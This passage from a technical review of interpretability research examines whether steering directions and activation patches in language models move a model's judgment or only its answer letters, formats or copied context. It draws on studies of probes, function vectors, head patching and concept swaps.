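| Depth | Letter effect minus label effect (probability scale) |
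|---|---|
| 50% | −0.06 |
| 62.5% | +0.10 |
| 75% | +0.24 |
| 87.5% | +0.21 |

The researchers also took the direction from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question or the options. This removed 98% of the letter effect, but the effect on the labels was also close to zero, so it didn't produce a useful judgment direction either.

Two other datasets gave mixed results. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma, Llama and Mistral followed the letters more than the judgment under every changed key, while Qwen did the reverse. Qwen was the most accurate model under some keys, but Gemma was also fairly accurate (64% to 67%) and still followed the letters, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

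On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the judgment had the stronger effect on the answer under all five changed keys, averaged over models. But in this experiment Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the network, where the judgment also had the stronger effect on NormBank. Depth may therefore have mattered more than the dataset. This explanation doesn't apply to Qwen, which they steered at the same layer in both experiments.

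The pattern on NormBank doesn't depend on the steering method. Adding directions to selected attention heads gave the same ordering in three models. This method failed in Llama even under the original key, so Gao and colleagues left Llama out of this comparison.

### A correctness direction under three formats

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a steering direction that mostly followed a model's judgment of whether its own answer was correct. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four datasets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer and judged whether it was correct, replying Yes or No. The direction was the average hidden state for answers that were in fact correct, minus the average for incorrect ones.

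They added this direction three quarters of the way through the network while the model replied in one of three formats. The margin is the logit of the reply meaning "correct" minus the logit of the reply meaning "incorrect". They varied the strength from −1 to +1, where one unit is one standard deviation of the hidden states along the direction.

| Format | Margin change per unit | Model–dataset pairs with a positive effect | Rise in "correct" verdicts from −1 to +1 |
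|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 2.39 | 14 of 14 | 9.3 points |
| A/B (A means correct) | 1.30 | 14 of 14 | 4.3 points |
| B/A (B means correct) | 0.46 | 13 of 14 | 2.7 points |

Random directions, and directions built from shuffled labels, moved the margin by at most 0.005 per unit.

The last two slopes would be equal in size but opposite in sign if the direction only favoured A over B, and identical if it only moved the judgment. Splitting them as before gives 0.88 for the judgment and 0.42 for the letter A, so about two thirds of the effect under A/B followed the judgment. The effect on the letter A is odd, because the direction comes from prompts that asked for Yes or No. Perhaps the models treat both "Yes" and "A" as the default reply.

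The letter preference was nearly absent at half depth, where the slopes were 0.61 under A/B and 0.49 under B/A. At nine tenths of the depth, the B/A slope was −0.16, so adding the "correct" direction made the model slightly more inclined to call its answer incorrect.

Jang and colleagues steered only in these three formats. They didn't steer when "No" meant correct or when the question was negated, where a preference for the word "Yes" and the judgment would favor opposite answers.

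### Removing the expression from a probe

For negation, Jang and colleagues again took the difference of means from Yes/No prompts, this time at the final layer, and used it as a linear probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers.

A simple model shows why negation is a problem for such a probe. Suppose a late hidden state contains the judgment j (+1 for correct, −1 for incorrect) along a direction J, and the upcoming reply (+1 for Yes, −1 for No) along a perpendicular direction S. The reply has the same sign as the judgment when the question is "Is the answer correct?" and the opposite sign when it is "Is the answer incorrect?"

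h_correct? = jJ + jS

h_incorrect? = jJ − jS

h_correct? − h_incorrect? = 2jS

A probe trained on the affirmative question can't separate J from S, so its weights are w = J + S. On the negated question, its score becomes j(|J|² − |S|²), which has the wrong sign if S is longer than J. But the hidden states for the same input under the two questions differ only along S, so a researcher can find S by comparing them, without knowing which answers are correct.

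Jang and colleagues did this with more kinds of instruction. They collected differences between hidden states for the same input under five reply formats: Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A and a full sentence. They added differences between affirmative and negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a reply is safe. After subtracting the average difference for each kind of pair, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the differences varied most. They kept as many directions as stayed stable when estimated from separate halves of the data, typically eight. They call the result the expression subspace. If E has these directions as its columns, the adjusted probe is

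w_adjusted = (I − EEᵀ)w

About half of the original probe's squared length lay in the subspace. The table gives the AUROC of both probes and of a probe trained directly on each format.

| Task and instruction | Original probe | Adjusted probe | Probe trained on this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, Yes means correct | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness, No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
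| Correctness, False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

In every row except the first, the subspace was estimated without using the instruction being tested. For the entailment and safety rows, the negated examples came from the correctness task. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing the directions along which hidden states vary most made the probe worse under negation.

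The averages include some reversals. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.174 on the negated question, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. The adjusted probe reached 0.829. The simple model predicts such a reversal when S is longer than J.

The original probe worked almost as well when the answers were letters or sentences, with an AUROC on average within 0.009 of probes trained on those formats. It did worse when "Yes" or "No" changed meaning, mostly in late layers. At half depth, its AUROC was 0.786 for the ordinary question and 0.783 for the negated one. At nine tenths of the depth, it was 0.813 for the ordinary question and 0.632 for the negated one.

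Jang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's own Yes or No, then applied the adjusted version to the negated question. Where the model's two replies expressed opposite judgments, the probe predicted its reply to the affirmative question with an AUROC of 0.953. They interpret this as a stable judgment that the model failed to express. But a model that overlooks the negation gives the same word both times, and its hidden states may then be nearly the same too. A probe would then predict the affirmative reply even if it detected only the word the model was about to output. The evidence is stronger where the model usually handled the negation correctly. Qwen2.5-14B's two replies on TriviaQA expressed the same judgment 79% of the time, and there the unadjusted probe scored 0.085 at predicting the affirmative reply, while the adjusted one scored 0.933.

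None of this shows that the model uses the adjusted direction, because Jang and colleagues didn't steer with it. Adding it under the negated question would be a natural next experiment.

### Why the two studies differ

Gao and colleagues found that their directions mostly controlled symbols, while Jang and colleagues found that theirs mostly controlled judgments. Both teams added their main directions at about three quarters of the network's depth and used three of the same models, so neither depth nor the choice of models is likely to explain the difference in their main results.

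The source of the direction probably matters more. Gao and colleagues built theirs from prompts where each letter always stood for the same label, then tested it with the same letters. Jang and colleagues built theirs from Yes/No prompts and tested it with letters they hadn't used to build it. If they had built it from A/B prompts, it might have reversed when the letters were swapped to B/A.

Gao and colleagues' data support this explanation. They averaged directions built under all six keys, so that the letters largely cancelled out, and scaled this balanced direction to the original length. With the original direction, the letter effect exceeded the label effect by an average of 0.58 over the 108 conditions. With the balanced direction, the label effect was larger by 0.96, although the letter effect remained slightly larger in Mistral. Under the original key, the balanced direction moved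 the margin by only 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original direction, so most of the original success depended on the letters. The test used the same six keys that were used to build the balanced direction, so it doesn't show that balancing works for other keys.

The tasks may also have contributed. Jang and colleagues' models could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, while Gao and colleagues' models were right about half the time on NormBank. If a model's judgment is weak or often disagrees with the dataset, the average difference contains less of that judgment, and a perfectly consistent answer letter makes up a larger share of the difference.

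In each study, the judgment has more influence near the middle of the network, and the symbol has more influence later. This fits the account in which the model selects an option before retrieving its letter.

An effect that survives a change of letters may still not reflect correctness. Yu and colleagues found that a correctness vector can amplify whichever answer the model already prefers. That preference would also survive a change of letters. If Jang and colleagues' direction works this way, adding it should lower the margin where the model already leans towards "incorrect". Jang and colleagues report average slopes, which don't test this prediction. Separate slopes for answers that the model accepts and rejects would test it.

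### Patching a place into a different set of symbols

A patch can also work regardless of the symbols that label the options. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used the colour questions on which Mueller and colleagues had transferred the correct option's place without its letter. They trained a patch of 16 directions at the last token position in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. The training aimed to make the recipient give the first, second, third and fourth options the same probabilities as the donor did, whatever their symbols. The options were labelled with assorted capital letters, such as X, C, P and A.

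They then kept the patch fixed and changed the answer symbols. The patch succeeded if the recipient answered with its own symbol for the option in the same position as the donor's answer. Without the patch, the success rate is about 33%, because the correct position is the same in both prompts for one of the three equally weighted groups of pairs.

The patch succeeded on every pair when both prompts used lower-case letters. Copying from a prompt with digits into one with capital letters succeeded on 92% to 96% of pairs, depending on the training method. Copying from capital letters into digits succeeded on only 45% to 49%, even though the model answered 95% of the questions with digits correctly without a patch. After allowing for the 33%, the patch moved perhaps a quarter of the answers it should have moved.

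Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace encodes the place independently of the donor's symbols, but that the model doesn't rely on the subspace alone when the options have digits. A patch can therefore transfer well out of a format but poorly into it, which an experiment testing only one direction would miss.

A full-state patch at the same site was less selective. With a capital-letter donor and a digit recipient, it produced the right digit on 7% of pairs. On 44%, the model answered with the donor's letter, which wasn't among the recipient's options.

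### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Arithmetic allows a different test, because a problem can be written in several forms without changing its answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same arithmetic problems as expressions, word problems and Python code. Accuracy on multiplication varied a good deal between forms. The largest model got 97% of the products right in code, 75% as expressions and 65% as word problems.

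The researchers asked whether the model uses a different mechanism for each form or a shared one that it sometimes sets wrongly. They examined individual MLP neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. For each form, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards in the largest model by how much patching them at the last position changed the answer. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms.

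Next, they found sums that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. They used three kinds of patch:

- a matched donor, with the same numbers as the failed problem
- a mismatched donor, with different numbers
- random neurons, equal in number to the shared ones

In the 8-billion-parameter model, matched donors from code or word problems repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions written as expressions, and 80% to 85% of multiplications. For division, word-problem donors repaired about 90%, while code donors gave more variable results. Patching random neurons repaired almost no failures.

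Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the activation of shared neurons, not from separate circuits. The patches show that the same neurons can deliver the right number to the output whichever form the question takes. But a probe could already decode the answer at the last position by layer 19, and the patch extended through the final layer, so the donor run may have supplied a finished answer. Since "56" is the same token in every form, copying it would correct the output without repairing any computation.

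The mismatched donor separates some of these possibilities. If the neurons carry the answer, patching from a donor computing 6 × 9 should make the failed 7 × 8 prompt output 54. If the patch only puts the network in a better state for arithmetic, the output should be 56. A result of 54 would still not show that the two forms share the computation that leads to the answer. To test that, a researcher could patch only one of the numbers, at an earlier layer, and check whether the model computes a product that neither prompt would have produced alone.

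### Multiple choice and free text

Steering scores can change completely when a question no longer lists answer options. Gao and colleagues applied three published directions to Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using both lettered and open questions. Three language models scored the open replies from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The refusal direction raised the margin for the refusing option by about 3.3 but didn't increase refusal in open replies (−0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The sycophancy direction produced no gain on lettered questions but raised the score for open replies by 1.11. The hallucination direction raised both measures. Steering was stronger on the open questions, so the effect sizes aren't comparable between formats.

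Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the source of such a difference without steering towards an answer. They gave three models 60 descriptions of symptoms and asked them to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to emergency care. In one version, four lettered options followed the description. In the other, the model replied freely and two language models assigned the reply to one of the four levels.

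| Model | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The smallest model was more accurate in free text and the other two were less accurate, though the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. The smallest model got 14 cases right only in free text. In the multiple-choice format, it answered all 14 with option B, a visit within weeks, when the right answer was C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

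The model favors certain recommendations rather than the letter B. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 23 other assignments of letters to options, it kept choosing the same recommendation far more often than the same letter. The new assignments also raised its accuracy to 69.8%, almost the free-text level. The original key therefore seems to have combined badly with this preference. New assignments barely changed the other two models' accuracy, so the key doesn't explain their differences.

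To find where the formats diverge, the researchers trained probes to detect emergencies. On the tokens of the description, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.95 in every model. It was almost identical in the two formats because the options came after the description and so couldn't affect its hidden states. At the last token before the reply, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in the Gemma models and to chance in Qwen.

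Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the formats differ mainly in how the model turns clinical information into an answer. The drop at the last token is weak support for this, since it was about as large in free text as in multiple choice. The probe's chance-level accuracy doesn't mean that Qwen had lost the information, since the model went on to answer three quarters of the multiple-choice cases correctly. The probe used only 60 cases and a single layer, so it may have missed the information.

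The causal tests showed little effect. In the smallest model, steering along features associated with the format, or removing them, changed at most two of the 60 answers. The researchers plan to patch the last token's state between the two versions of each case. The choice of layer will matter because a late-layer state from a free-text run is already specialized for producing the first word of a sentence. Copying it into the multiple-choice prompt could stop the model from producing a letter, even if the state also contains the right recommendation.

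## Moving a decision between prompts and tasks

Moving a decision between prompts that ask for different things, such as an addition and a subtraction, is harder than moving it between answer formats, where the question stays the same. If the recipient's answer changes after a patch between different tasks, the patch may have transferred the donor's answer. It may instead have transferred an instruction about which operation to perform, which the model then applied to the recipient's numbers. Or it may have transferred general context, meaning traces of the donor's words, numbers and layout that make the model act as though it had read parts of both prompts.

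Suppose the recipient prompt asks what time is two hours before 6:00, so the correct answer is 4:00. The table gives the expected answer after a patch from each of four donors.

| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | If the answer moved | If the operation moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours after 6:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| Three hours after 7:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 8:00 |
| Three hours before 10:00 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 4:00 |
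| One hour after 3:00 | 4:00 | 4:00 | 8:00 |

The first donor is the least informative. It differs from the recipient only in the operation, so copying its answer and copying its operation both give 8:00. The donor in the third row is a same-operation control. Donor and recipient both subtract, so if 7:00 becomes more likely, a change of operation can't be the reason. The donor in the last row is a same-answer control. It has the same answer as the recipient, so a move to 8:00 can't come from copying the donor's answer.

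If the transferred state carried only general context, it would tend to raise the probability of the donor's answer along with other times, right or wrong, that the donor prompt makes likely. An unrelated donor, such as a question about the capital of France, gives a baseline for the effect of inserting any foreign state. It contains no time and no operation on times, so any shift it causes between 4:00 and 8:00 must come from the insertion itself.

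### Function vectors

The best-known evidence that an operation can move without an answer comes from function vectors, the kind of steering vector that Shih and colleagues tested. Todd and colleagues introduced them in 2023, with a method that has four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model many prompts with solved examples of one task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:".
2. They record the output of each attention head at the last token and average it over the prompts.
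3. They patch each average into prompts with scrambled examples, keep the few heads that do most to restore the task, and add their averages together.
4. They add this sum to the last token's hidden state in a bare prompt, such as "fast:". If the method works, the model answers "slow".

The same vector has to produce "slow" after "fast" and "dry" after "wet", so it can't work by carrying one particular answer.

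A vector built from one wording of a task might still fail on another. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and plurals, and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf used a simpler method to build each vector, taking the difference between the last token's mean state in 15 prompts with solved examples and its mean state in 15 prompts without any. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Building a vector on one template and testing it on another gives 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

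Vectors that worked on their original template mostly worked on the others too. For past tenses and plurals, accuracy on the original template ranged from 82% to 100%, depending on the model. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the best tasks fell by less than 10 percentage points on new templates. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for English-to-Spanish translation, mostly because a few templates gave weak vectors. In the two Gemma models, accuracy on plurals fell by less than half a point.

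The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors is a weak predictor of how well steering transfers between them. In Nadaf's sample, its correlation with accuracy after transfer was between −0.20 and +0.13. Adding it to a regression that already included the task explained at most 1.1% more of the variance. An earlier, smaller study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57, but steering barely worked on two of those tasks, so the correlation reflected differences between tasks and not between templates.

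The task, and how well the model already does it, predicted steering accuracy much better. Accuracy without examples or steering correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87. For hypernyms (a dog is an animal), steering reached 90% accuracy in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 9% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors seem to bring out abilities the model already has. They also don't look like lists of answers, because when Nadaf applied the unembedding to them directly, the highest-scoring words were incoherent, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy.

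The accuracies are the best over all the layers and strengths that Nadaf tried, so a setting chosen in advance would do worse. A more important limitation is that every template names its task. For example, "The opposite of X is" already specifies the operation, so the vector only has to reinforce it. The 4,032 transfers therefore show that the vector works across wordings, but not that it could make a model give a synonym in response to an antonym prompt.

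### A head that repairs its own prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested the harder case, where the recipient prompt requires a different operation. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and kind of question, Quirke zeroed the outputs of attention heads to find those whose removal hurt performance on that kind more than on the others.

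Clock times in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a promising case. Removing the five chosen heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. The most important head is in the first layer. After removing it, Quirke restored its normal output at the prompt tokens, which repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it only at the answer tokens repaired 0.06. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question, as one would expect if it registers whether to add or subtract.

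Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. However, the patch had carried over general context rather than the operation. In a control where both prompts used the same operation, the log probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.338. Other candidates also became more likely, including distractors that only had the right format.

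This is unsurprising because a head in the first layer combines the vectors of the prompt's words before later layers have computed anything from them, so its output can easily carry much of the prompt's wording. Each kind of question has only 25 items, and the two figures come without confidence intervals. It therefore isn't certain that the control's effect is larger, but the conclusion requires only that the two effects are similar.

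Other heads repaired their own prompts even more completely, and most had almost no effect in a different one.

| Model and kind of question | Damage repaired in the head's own prompt | Change in the donor's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, first head | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons, second head | 1.04 | −0.02 |
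| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

A head's output can repair a damaged prompt but fail to transfer a decision to another prompt. In a repair, the rest of the prompt still specifies the right operation, so the head's output only has to fit in with it. A transfer is different because the output has to override the word "before", which other heads can still read. In an AND arrangement, where the model adds only if two heads both register addition, restoring one head can repair all the damage in its own prompt, but copying that head's output into a subtraction prompt does nothing. A failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out that the head carries part of the instruction.

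The same-answer control was also useful for another component, a set of four directions that Quirke found in one Qwen head. These directions carry information about choosing from an ordered list, such as the largest number or the latest date. Injecting this signal at a later layer raised the donor's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 as the strength doubled and doubled again. However, donors that shared the recipient's answer could have comparable effects, and the strongest injection changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided. The steady increase therefore isn't enough to show that these directions control the choice, although such increases are often taken as a sign of control.

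### Filling a gap and overriding an instruction

A method that never detects transfer would produce the same failures, so Quirke also tested the method on a state known to transfer. Adding a function vector for a comparison task to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify which comparison to make raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly called for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero.

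The contrast explains why function vectors can succeed where the heads failed. The vector supplies what the incomplete prompt leaves out, and nothing there contradicts it, but in the explicit prompt it competes with an instruction that the model can attend to at every layer. The vector also differs from the heads in content, because averaging over many prompts removes most of the context specific to any one of them.

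Steering can override an instruction, at least in a toy model. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times, from different random starting points, to add and subtract single digits. In one of the three models, the hidden state at the operation symbol came to encode the operation compactly. Adding a difference of means there switched the operation on 94% of items, compared with 4% before steering and 33% for the most effective random vector of equal size. The other two models also learned the task perfectly but didn't form such a state, so they weren't suitable for this test.

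None of this shows that the method could detect an operation carried by attention heads in a full-sized model, so Quirke doesn't claim that no such state exists. The transfer test with all its controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, though each model and each type appears at least once. The experiments moved only individual heads or small sets of them, so they could have missed an instruction spread over many heads or held in the residual stream or the MLPs.

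### Choosing the right option and eliminating the wrong ones

Two prompts can also ask for different operations that should lead to the same choice. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with one of two instructions, to pick out the correct options or to pick out the wrong ones. Both told the model to reason step by step first. As with negated questions, the answer key doesn't change, but models don't always reach the same conclusion under both instructions.

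The researchers ended every prompt with an extra token that the model had never seen in training. For each question, they saved the token's hidden states under both instructions and swapped them between the two prompts. They swapped the states in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. They chose these layers because the two instructions produced clearly different states there, not because patching them improved the answers. The datasets were 4,607 questions from MMLU and 1,015 Chinese medical exam questions from MedQA.

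Agreement in the table is the number of questions answered correctly under both instructions, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one. The table gives all figures as percentages, before and after the exchange.

| Model and dataset | "Choose" prompt with "eliminate" state | "Eliminate" prompt with "choose" state | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
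| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Exchanging the states improved agreement and accuracy in both directions, and each of the eight new accuracies is higher than both of the original ones for that model and dataset. This is odd for a transferred decision. If the extra token's state carried the whole decision, the exchange would have swapped the two prompts' answers. On MedQA, Qwen's accuracy with the "choose" prompt would then have fallen to the 74.4% that the "eliminate" prompt had scored, and agreement would not have changed.

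A partial transfer could produce this pattern. The recipient might keep its own answer when it is confident and adopt the donor's otherwise, which would work much like a vote between the two prompts. Combining the unpatched answers from both instructions gave Qwen 80.2% on MedQA, almost the same as the patched "choose" prompt. Alternatively, the state may carry the instruction rather than the answer, so that the model both looks for the right option and rules out the wrong ones. Consistent with this, Gao, Liu and colleagues found that the exchange increased the number of wrong options the model eliminated more often than it reduced that number.

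A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under both wordings of the instruction. Another possible explanation for a higher score is therefore that the patch merely made the model's answers under the two wordings agree more often. The agreement measure also tends to rise with accuracy. The MedQA figures for Qwen imply a real but modest drop, from about 19% to 16%, in the share of questions answered correctly under exactly one wording.

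The controls replaced the state with zeros or random numbers, and both changed the model's replies much more than the exchange did. They show that the content of the state matters, but they are harsher disturbances, so they can't show whether another disturbance as mild as the exchange would also have raised accuracy. Up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning separate the patched state from the answer, so a small early change could lead the model to reason differently.

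Two further comparisons would help to determine what the exchange transfers. The first is to count how often the recipient adopts the donor's answer on questions where the two instructions originally led to different answers. The second is to use a donor with the opposite instruction but a different question. This donor carries the instruction without the answer to the recipient's question, so if accuracy still rose, the exchange would be transferring something other than the decision.

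### From written reasoning to a direct answer

Models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, as in chain-of-thought prompting. Copying a hidden state from that reasoning into a run where the model must answer immediately might therefore improve the answer. Again, the state could carry the finished answer, a method for solving the problem, or the context of the longer text.

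Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried this on 32 arithmetic word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model solved 66% of the problems with written reasoning and 31% when answering directly. The researchers patched each attention head's output at each reasoning token into the direct prompt, just after the words "The answer is". Patching single heads had little effect, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of these together.

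They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the patched run's next-token probabilities were from those of the run with reasoning. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for completely different ones. The patch reduced it from 0.387 to 0.242 on average. Patching in heads from the reasoning on a different, randomly chosen problem reduced it by less, and random activations did not produce the improvement.

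Donors from other problems may lower the divergence because part of what the patch transfers is a general aid to reasoning, or because it transfers the style of answer that follows written reasoning. On one addition problem, another problem's reasoning brought the divergence down to 0.19, while the problem's own reasoning left it at 0.40. The two prompts also contained different solved examples, one with reasoning and one without, so the patch could have transferred only the answer style. That would lower the divergence too, because the measure covers all possible next tokens and not just the right number.

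The selection of heads adds to the doubt. For each problem, Dura and colleagues chose the heads by how close they brought that same problem to the target distribution, even when the donor was a different problem. They could choose among states from every token of the real reasoning, but had only one random activation per head in the random control. Some of the advantage over the control may come from having more candidates. Selecting the heads on one set of problems and testing them on another would remove that part of the advantage.

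In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report a much larger effect. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. For each question, they copied the hidden state from every token of the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They did this three layers from the end of the network. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Averaged over tasks, 17% of states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

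From these labels they built a separate direction for each question,

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

where c⁺ is the average of that question's recovering states and c⁻ the average of its failed ones. They then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model continue.

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Tokens written (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
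| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% | 1 / 1 |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% | 197 / 245 |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 / 19 |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% | 4 / 6 |
| Direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% | 8 / 15 |

The directions outperformed the reasoning they came from, at about a tenth of the length. They also produced the right answer on 64% of the questions that Llama got wrong with both ordinary prompts, and on 70% of the questions that Qwen got wrong with both.

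Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions, the direct prompt's state space contains a direction that leads to the right answer. That is true, but they used the correct answers to find it, trying around 200 states per question and keeping those that made the model answer correctly. Most of the tasks are multiple choice, so a state that makes the model favour the letter C can pass this test on a question whose answer is C, even if the model hasn't worked out the answer. On the six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of Qwen's states passed, close to the 50% expected by chance.

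Qwen's results on one of these tasks, which asks for yes-or-no judgments about causes, fit this explanation well. A linear probe could hardly distinguish recovering states from failed ones on new questions (AUROC 0.52), so recovering states had little in common across questions that such a probe could detect. Yet the questions' own directions raised accuracy to 86%. Both results make sense if a recovering state mainly favours "Yes" when the answer is yes and "No" when it is no.

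Averaging the directions over a task removed all of the gain, even on the questions they came from. Averaging should preserve a shared instruction, such as "work through the steps briefly", and cancel out answers that differ from question to question. The averaged direction did make the models write more, 8 and 15 tokens instead of 1, so it seems to have carried a general tendency to elaborate. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but this first attempt brought no improvement either.

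The arithmetic tasks fit this pattern less well. With the question's own direction, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens on school maths problems and 55 on longer calculations. On one problem, it had answered 121 directly, but with the direction it wrote out a sum and arrived at 71. In such cases, the edited state starts a calculation rather than just producing a number. The edited state could still hold an intermediate result from the reasoning, since the patch came from the same problem.

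A control with a wrong target would show how much the selection of states contributes. The researchers could pick a wrong answer for each question, label the states that produce it as "recovering", and build directions in the same way. If these directions produced the chosen wrong answers nearly as often as the original directions produced correct ones, the method could impose an answer, and its success would not be evidence that the model had found one. The average of failed states already suggests this, because it pushed accuracy far below that of the direct prompt.

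### Changing what the model computes from

The cleanest way to rule out a copied answer is to edit an intermediate result that the model uses to reach its answer, because the new answer then has to come from the model's own computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports edits of this kind. It introduces a method for finding the directions in a hidden state that correspond to words the model could say, even if it never says them.

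The method, the Jacobian lens, starts by asking how a small change to the hidden state at one layer and position would change the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts to get one matrix per layer,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

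where t is the position of the change and t′ a position where its effect appears. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(ℓ) gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate this general readiness to say a word from the use that one particular text makes of it.

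To swap two concepts, the researchers read how much of each vector the hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts. If u is the vector for "spider" and v the vector for "ant", and if for simplicity both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the edit is

h_new = h + (b − a)(u − v)

where a = u·h and b = v·h. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" then has 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays as it was. This resembles a subspace patch, except that it needs no donor prompt.

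The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes two of the resulting experiments. In one, Claude had to give a number of legs, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In the other, a swap changed the word Claude used to end a planned rhyme. The rhyme is weaker evidence about computation, because the swapped-in concept may simply be the word the model then writes. In the leg experiment, the answer 6 wasn't one of the swapped concepts, so later layers must have derived the number of legs from "ant".

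An association between "ant" and "six" might still be enough to produce that result. Asking several questions about the same animal would test this. If the same swap changed the answer from 8 to 6 when the question was about legs, and from "arachnid" to "insect" when it was about the animal's class, the edit would have changed the animal while the prompt still determined the operation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations do work this way, and that many operations can use the same content.

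They don't expect every task to use it, however. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A swap should therefore change the answer only on tasks that use the representation. If swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs but not the grammar of the next sentence, the edit would not have failed, because the grammar doesn't depend on the concept.

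The layer chosen for the swap matters here as well. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows the word the model is about to write. It shows concepts the model may be reasoning with only in the layers between, so a swap made too late would change the next word but not the calculation behind it. The method also works only for concepts that a single token can name, which excludes many of the decisions researchers would like to move.

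## Information that can be read but does not move the answer

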